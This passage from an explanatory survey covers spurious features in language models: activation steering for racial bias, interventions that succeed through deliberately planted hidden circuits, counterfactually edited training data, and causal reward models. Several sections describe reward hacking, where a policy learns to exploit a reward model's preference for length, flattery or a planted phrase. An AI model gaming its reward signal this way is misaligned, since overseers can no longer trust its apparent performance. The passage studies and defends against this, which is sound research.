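The effect of race fell in seven of the eight tests. Anderson and colleagues suggest that layer 10 contains a representation of race that the network uses for both tasks, but a share of 1.6% is weak support for that. The edit adds the same vector to the activations for a Black defendant and for his counterfactual, which leaves the difference between them unchanged, whereas affine editing removes the difference along the chosen direction. The reductions must therefore come from how later steps process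 the edited activations. For example, the predictions might have moved closer to 0 or 1, where they have less room to differ.

Anderson and colleagues also report that steering mainly reduced the direct effect of race, not the effect through correlated features. However, the mediator in their formulas is layer 10, so a direct effect is one that bypasses that layer, and it may still run through a feature such as the number of earlier offences. Their results therefore cannot separate justified from unjustified paths, which PopResume tries to do.

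### Patches that work for the wrong reason

A patch combines activations from two different inputs, and the combination might be one that no single input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push a network's activations outside their normal range. This can trigger circuits that ordinary inputs leave inactive, so the output may change as expected for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works.

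*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) built such circuits on purpose, because nobody knows in advance which patches in an ordinary model succeed for the right reason. Liu and Chen added units to four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. These units became active only when their input exceeded the highest value any test sentence produced, so the models' answers to the test sentences stayed the same. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after sentences such as "The king from Paris said that". After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the added units off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through those units.

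On the pronoun task, two standard measures of unusual activations at the point of the patch did worse than guessing at identifying suspicious patches, because the patches that worked through the added units tended to look more normal than the others. Liu and Chen's test instead restricts each later neuron to its usual range and measures how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when the added circuit pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

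Methods that search for the most effective direction were especially vulnerable. When Liu and Chen ran one such search on models with the easily detected circuits, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended on those circuits. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on neurons outside their usual range. The figure was about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, but only for a search that Liu and Chen barred from using the genuine directions. The problem may therefore be rare in practice, although their test would miss circuits that keep every neuron within its usual range.

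This matters more for explaining a model than for correcting its decisions. An employer can measure interview rates to confirm that an edit closed the gap, even without knowing the mechanism. But without knowing the mechanism, the employer has less reason to expect the same result from a new prompt.

The evidence that these edits work on new prompts is mixed. The directions that Karvonen and Marks estimated from artificial scenarios worked on real résumés and with several companies' details. They cite a study in which Nguyen and Tan removed racial information from two smaller models. Bias fell by about half, but the edit transferred poorly to prompts with a different format. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may also carry other information, whether or not it is correlated with race. That information could matter in one task but not in another.

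Karvonen and Marks also tried to use activations under simple prompts to predict which models would become biased under realistic ones. Models with more internal features related to race or sex seemed to develop larger gaps, but the study had too few models and too many ways to run the analysis for a firm conclusion.

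## Training on counterfactual examples

Editing activations corrects a model that has already learned a spurious feature. A developer can also try to prevent the model from learning it by adding counterfactual examples to the training data. An auditor who swaps the name on a résumé changes an irrelevant detail and expects the same answer. Someone can also create a training example by changing the relevant part of a text, updating the label to match and leaving the rest alone.

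### Edits that flip the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. Each rewritten review had to fit its new label and stay coherent, and workers had to avoid unnecessary changes. For example, one worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a description of a sports film's scene and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

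Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 reviews of horror films, of which 700 are negative. If editors rewrite each review to reverse its label and add the new versions to the dataset, it will contain 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive horror reviews, so the genre will no longer predict the label. Rebalancing does the same for a recorded feature, but adding rewritten reviews does it for every feature the editors leave unchanged, including those nobody has noticed.

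Kaushik and colleagues collected counterfactual versions of 2,440 reviews, each edited to change the sentiment. They read each one and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They also collected counterfactual examples for sentence inference, where a model classifies whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Three other workers checked each new sentence pair, and the team discarded about 9% of the data.

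They then trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. When trained only on original reviews, it correctly classified 79.3% of original reviews it had not seen but only 55.7% of rewritten ones. When trained on both kinds, it reached 81.7% on the original reviews and 92.0% on the rewritten ones. BERT's accuracy fell less on the rewritten reviews, but it fell by more than 30 points on sentence inference when the premises were rewritten.

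The edits also removed a known shortcut. The task is to compare two sentences, but a network given only one of them, the hypothesis, could label 69% of the original pairs correctly. After training on both original and rewritten hypotheses, such a network did little better than guessing.

### Results on other data

The rewritten test texts came from the same group of workers as the rewritten training texts, so a model could do well on them by learning how these workers edit. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested the method on sentence pairs from ten other kinds of text. They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 8,300 original and rewritten pairs, and compared it with the same model trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The rewritten pairs gave no advantage. Adding them to the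 1,700 originals improved results, but using a similar number of ordinary pairs helped just as much.

Rewritten texts repeat most of their originals, so they expose a model to less varied language. The dataset with rewritten pairs contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary dataset. Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying for edits as training data if an edit takes as long as writing a new example.

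Training on the rewritten pairs lowered accuracy on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which inserts a negation without changing whether the sentence is true. Accuracy was lower than after training on ordinary pairs, and even lower than after training on the 1,700 originals. Negation was already associated with contradiction in the original data, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened this association. An editor who wants a contradiction can simply insert "not". Editing therefore balances the features it leaves unchanged, but it can strengthen the link between the features it changes and the label.

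Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a further problem: training on edits can stop a model from learning relevant features that the editors did not change. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, explain this with a small model. Let a be what the edited words add to a review's score and b what the unedited words add. If the edit exactly reverses the first part, the original scores a + b and its twin scores −a + b. With σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) as the probability of a positive label, the training loss for the pair is

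−log σ(a + b) − log σ(a − b)

For any a, the loss is smallest when b is zero. For example, if a is 2, the loss is 0.25 when b is 0 and 0.36 when b is 1. Training on such pairs therefore pushes b, the weight of the unedited words, towards zero.

That is the desired result for the word "horror", but the same happens to relevant phrases that a worker leaves in place. For example, one worker made a positive sentence negative by adding that there was hardly any reason to keep watching, but kept the praise for the film's shocking ending. Together, the two versions give a model no evidence that this praise indicates a good review.

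Such omissions are common because there are many ways to reverse a review's sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers revise each review. Both workers changed only about a quarter of the places that either one changed, and 16% in the longest reviews.

### Contrastive training on pairs

Most of this work on classifiers is now history, since it used small models from 2018 to 2020. The later studies asked how to get more out of the same edits. Qiu and colleagues kept each original and its twin in the same training batch and added a contrastive loss, which makes a model's internal vectors similar for texts with the same label and different for texts with different labels. For a text i, a text p with the same label and all texts n with a different label, the loss is the average over p of

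−log [exp(s_ip/τ) / (exp(s_ip/τ) + Σ_n exp(s_in/τ))]

Here s is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and τ controls how strongly the loss separates them. The texts with a different label include the original's twin, which differs only in the edited words, and unrelated texts, which differ in everything. To tell the original from the unrelated texts, the model has to use the unedited words too. Larger batches contain more unrelated texts, and accuracy rose with batch size up to a point, then levelled off or fell slightly.

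The table shows average accuracy on datasets from other sources, with training sets of equal size. The third column gives the accuracy of the better of two contrastive methods that used no edited texts.

| Task and model | Originals only | Originals, contrastive | Originals and edits | Originals and edits, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 85.4 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 87.1 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 89.9 |
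| Sentence inference, BERT | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 55.6 |
| Sentence inference, RoBERTa | 64.7 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 66.8 |

With ordinary training, the edits raised or lowered accuracy by less than one point, which agrees with Huang and colleagues. Combining the edits with contrastive training did best in every row, but only BERT clearly needed both. For RoBERTa, contrastive training without edits gave most of the gain on sentiment and more than half of it on sentence inference.

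Qiu and colleagues also report that the T5 model scored 64.5% on sentence inference when trained on 8,300 original and edited pairs, compared with 61.2% when trained on 20,000 original pairs. Almost all of this difference came from one of the five tests, which targets models that rely on words shared by the two sentences. On each of the other four, the scores were within 1.5 points of each other.

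### Edits made by language models

Because human editors are expensive, researchers developed ways to generate the edits automatically, such as *AutoCAD* (2022). Another model, the judge, usually then checks whether the label really changed. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of judge matters. Five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edited film reviews, news articles and sentence pairs, using two prompting methods. Ninety people labelled a sample of 45 edits for each combination, and 15 models also judged the edits.

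According to the human labels, every edit to a sentence pair changed the label, but only some edits to longer texts did. Depending on the model and method, 62% to 87% of edits to news articles and 42% to 73% of edits to film reviews changed the label. If nobody checked the edited reviews, 27% to 58% of them would enter the training data with the wrong label.

The judges often disagreed with people, and in both directions. For one set of edits by Qwen2.5-7B, people found that 62% of the film reviews had changed sentiment, while the same model as judge put the share at 86%. For sentence pairs, people found a change in 100% and the model in 56%. (These figures take the published differences as the human rate minus the judge's. The study describes the reverse, but that would put some rates above 100%.)

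Wang, Nguyen and colleagues counted how often each type of judge came closest to the human result and how often it was furthest away. Models from a different family that had not been fine-tuned on the task had the best ratio of closest to furthest, 2.17. Fine-tuned classifiers such as BERT, the usual judges in earlier studies, had the worst ratio, 0.54, although they were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts. Even the best judge was off by 22.78 percentage points on average, and the researchers conclude that people still need to check the edits. The human labels are also uncertain, because annotators agreed only moderately. Still, models trained on the edits with a judge's labels tended to be more accurate and more robust when those labels were closer to the human ones.

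A changed label shows that an edit had its intended effect, but not that it left everything else unchanged. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, faced a related problem, because their edits were meant to change a spurious feature while preserving the answer. They first automatically identified features that a fine-tuned model relies on without good reason, such as the word "not" in reviews. Llama 3.1-8B then rewrote examples until every answer was about equally common for each value of the feature. For example, if "not" appears in 700 negative reviews and 300 positive ones, Llama inserts a negation into 400 more positive reviews, such as by changing "remembering" a film to "cannot forget".

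Sun and colleagues checked each rewrite with the same language model or a simple measure, and allowed up to three attempts. They checked whether the spurious feature had changed as planned, which would not catch a rewrite that also altered the sentiment. Training on the resulting data still raised Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on two tests designed to expose shortcuts, from 69.4% to 72.3% on sentence inference and from 62.2% to 65.3% on recognising paraphrases. Accuracy on the original tasks changed little, falling by at most 0.6 points. Gemma 2-9B also improved when trained on the data that Llama had rewritten. Sun and colleagues did not compare rewriting with downsampling, which balances the same features without risking a faulty edit.

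### Spurious features in reward models

Training on human preferences usually involves a reward model, which scores answers. To build one, a developer shows people two answers to the same question Q and asks which is better. The reward model r then learns to predict their choices with the formula

P(A₁ preferred to A₂) = σ(r(Q, A₁) − r(Q, A₂))

Next, a reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO, adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If people tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model then learns to write longer answers. Flattery and formatting can cause the same problem, which researchers call reward hacking. A spurious feature can do more damage here than in a classifier, because the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model wrongly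 rewards.

### Penalising differences between lengths

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply counterfactual invariance to reward models: the score should stay the same when an irrelevant attribute Z changes. They consider edited examples impractical here, since turning an answer of 100 words into the answer its writer would have given in 50 is very hard. Their causal reward model therefore uses the MMD penalty that Veitch and colleagues had applied to classifiers. They sort answers into bins by length, or by another recorded attribute, and minimise

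−E[log σ(r(Q, A_w) − r(Q, A_l))] + λ Σ_{m,m′} MMD(P_m, P_m′)

A_w is the preferred answer, A_l is the rejected answer, and P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m. The unconditional version compares all answers across bins, while the conditional version compares preferred and rejected answers separately. As with classifiers, a low penalty does not guarantee invariance.

To test for flattery, the researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They trained Llama 3 8B with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test question. All 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of the questions with the standard reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

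The conditional version probably won because the researchers placed the phrase according to which answer was better, so 80% of the answers with the phrase were good ones. Using the unconditional penalty here is therefore the same mistake as requiring equal predictions at two hospitals with different rates of disease. Real raters read an answer before they choose, so the causal structure is different, and the result does not mean that developers should generally prefer the conditional version.

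The test also provides little evidence about flattery itself. The user suggested the correct answer in every question, so "Yes, you are right" was true. A model that used the phrase in 49 of 50 answers also would not have counted.

In another test, the language model classified reviews after training on data in which all the positive examples mentioned a certain concept, such as food. The table averages the results over three concepts per dataset. Bias measures how far the concept shifts predictions, regardless of direction, and accuracy is calculated only on reviews that mention the concept.

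| Reviews | Standard: bias | Standard: accuracy | Unconditional: bias | Unconditional: accuracy | Conditional: bias | Conditional: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 70.1% | 3.8 | 97.7% | 0.6 | 98.6% |
| IMDB films | 18.2 | 73.9% | 11.7 | 88.0% | 6.2 | 57.6% |
| Amazon shoes | 9.9 | 67.0% | 2.3 | 65.3% | 1.8 | 82.4% |

Both penalties reduced bias on all three datasets, but the model trained with the conditional penalty did barely better than guessing on film reviews. Standard training gave weak results for a model of this size. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the far smaller BERT classified about 90% of Yelp reviews correctly without having trained on any. Some of the improvement on Yelp may therefore come from comparison with a poor standard run.

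The penalty also reduced discrimination between demographic groups in hypothetical decisions such as who should get a kidney transplant. The average score for implicit discrimination, where lower is better, fell from 0.224 with the standard reward model to 0.158 with the conditional penalty and 0.107 with the unconditional one. The score for explicit discrimination fell from 0.018 to 0.009 with either penalty, compared with 0.007 before reinforcement learning.

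### Pairs that differ in one quality

A penalty on length needs someone to name length as the problem. Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, instead asks what makes an answer good. Its causal graph divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy and relevance, which determine quality, and spurious ones, which may be numerous and unknown. The method works as follows:

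1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the causal attributes.
2. The same model rewrites answers along one attribute at a time. It makes a good answer worse or a weak answer better, and the better version becomes the preferred one in a new pair.
3. Pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, also appear under an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the correct result is a tie.
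4. After a check of the rewrites, the developer keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong.
5. The reward model trains on the original and new pairs together.

With Δ for the difference between two scores, the loss is

−Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum runs over pairs with a preferred answer and the second over ties. The signs follow the researchers' description of what each term does. A tied pair contributes 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training moves the two scores closer together.

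Step 3 is necessary because the edits in step 2 can change more than they are meant to. A clearer answer is often longer too, so the new pairs could teach the model to reward length. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this and call the rewrites approximations. Step 3 places the same two answers under an unrelated question, which keeps the difference in length but removes the difference in quality.

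These ties don't guarantee that a reward model will ignore length. A model could reward length only when an answer is relevant to the question. It would then score every tied pair correctly but still favour longer answers among the relevant ones. The study's theoretical result doesn't rule this out. It shows that perfect edits would let a simple model recover the true causes of quality, but it assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. Step 3 is meant to handle cases where that assumption fails.

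The selection in step 4 can also concentrate bad edits. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 rewrites fail to change the quality but pass the check anyway. If the ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong on 80% of these but on only 30% of the good rewrites, the developer keeps 80 failures and 270 good pairs. The share of failures rises from 10% to 23%.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. They compared it with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds pairs to the training data. The table gives the accuracy of models based on Gemma 2-9B that compare two answers directly.

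| Reward model | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome's average gain over RRM was 5.3 points here and between 1.1 and 5.5 points in five other configurations. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning. Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat in three of the six configurations.

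Some of the gain may come from knowledge encoded in Gemini rather than from the causal design, since Gemini produced both the quality criteria and the new answers. Crome's advantage over RRM fell to 2.6 points when a weaker model, Gemma 3-27B, replaced Gemini. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining advantage as a sign that the method itself is effective.

On reWordBench, which paraphrases the texts or adds irrelevant material such as stray code, Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 changes. But Crome was also more accurate on the unchanged texts in RewardBench, and its accuracy fell by 19.8% on reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. It was therefore a better reward model overall but only slightly less sensitive to irrelevant changes. The tied pairs did contribute, since every version of Crome that included some kind of tie was more accurate than the version without any.

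### Separating the representation

CausalRM needs neither a named spurious feature nor edited answers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the reward model's internal vector for a question and answer into two smaller ones, a causal part z_c and a non-causal part z_n. Only z_c goes into the score. The training loss is

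L_pref + λ₁ L_KL(z_c) + λ₂ L_KL(z_n) + λ₃ L_rec − λ₄ L_adv

- L_pref is the usual preference loss, computed from z_c.
- The two L_KL terms are bottlenecks, which penalise each part for carrying more information than it needs.
- L_rec is the error when another network reconstructs the original vector from both parts together, so the parts cannot simply discard everything.
- L_adv is the error of an adversary, a network that tries to predict people's preferences from z_n. The adversary learns to make this error small, while the rest of the model learns to make it large.

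The last term is meant to keep anything relevant to the reward out of z_n, but it is less clear what keeps spurious features out of z_c. Suppose raters preferred the longer answer in 70% of the training pairs. If z_n recorded length, the adversary could use it to predict the raters' preferences, so training would drive length out of z_n. The reconstruction term favours keeping that information somewhere, so it would tend to end up in z_c, where it can affect the score. Nothing in the loss distinguishes a cause of people's preferences from a feature that merely correlates with them. The bottleneck on z_c may discard spurious features if they predict preferences less well than real quality does.

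CausalRM nevertheless gave correct maths solutions similar average scores regardless of length. Yang and colleagues grouped the solutions by length and compared the average score in each group. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other reward models' scores varied substantially and tended to fall as solutions got longer.

In a second test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset, then trained the reward models on it. In the test data, they added the phrase to each answer with a probability of 30%, whether it was preferred or rejected. The table shows how often each reward model picked the better answer, and the change in percentage points from the same type of model trained on unaltered data. GoalRM uses a contrastive objective, and InfoRM has a bottleneck but does not split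 the vector.

| Reward model | Same dataset | Change | Other datasets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 | 53.9% | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 | 56.9% | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 | 57.3% | −2.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 | 61.2% | −1.1 |

CausalRM lost the least. InfoRM lost about a third as much as the standard model on the same dataset, which supports the view that the bottleneck accounts for much of the benefit. A fixed opening phrase is also an easy case because it is unrelated to the content, whereas length and tone are harder to separate from quality.

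### Better reward models and better language models

A reward model is useful only if the language model trained with it improves. Yang and colleagues tested for this improvement on maths problems, where a program can check the final answers. The table compares each reward model's accuracy at picking the better solution with the share of problems the language model solved after PPO.

| Reward model | Picks better solution, same datasets | Picks better solution, other datasets | Problems solved, same datasets | Problems solved, other datasets |
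|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

The most accurate reward model produced the best language model, but accuracy was otherwise a poor predictor of language model performance. InfoRM's accuracy was within two points of the standard reward model's, yet the language model trained with it solved far fewer problems than before. As training continued, the language model's predicted reward and actual performance diverged sharply, a typical sign of reward hacking. Pairwise accuracy measures a reward model on existing answers, whereas PPO trains the language model to produce new answers that score well, including ones that exploit the reward model's mistakes. InfoRM had also resisted the planted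 phrase better than the standard reward model, so resisting one spurious feature did not protect it against others.

In dialogue, the model trained with CausalRM won 54.8% of comparisons against the model trained with the standard reward model, lost 12.1% and tied the rest. Against the model trained with GoalRM, it won 42.3% and lost 16.1%. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, judged the answers, and its judgments may be biased toward certain lengths or styles.

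The evidence for Crome comes from best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. With four answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 28.1% of cases and the standard reward model's in 13.9%. With 32 answers, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Srivastava and colleagues expected rare spurious features to matter more as the number of answers grows, but Crome's advantage stayed at about two to one. Best-of-N selection also puts less optimization pressure on a reward model than PPO does, because the language model isn't trained on the reward model's scores.

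All three teams used 2024 language models with at most 9 billion parameters. Their training data and tests differed, so comparing their gains doesn't show how the three designs rank.
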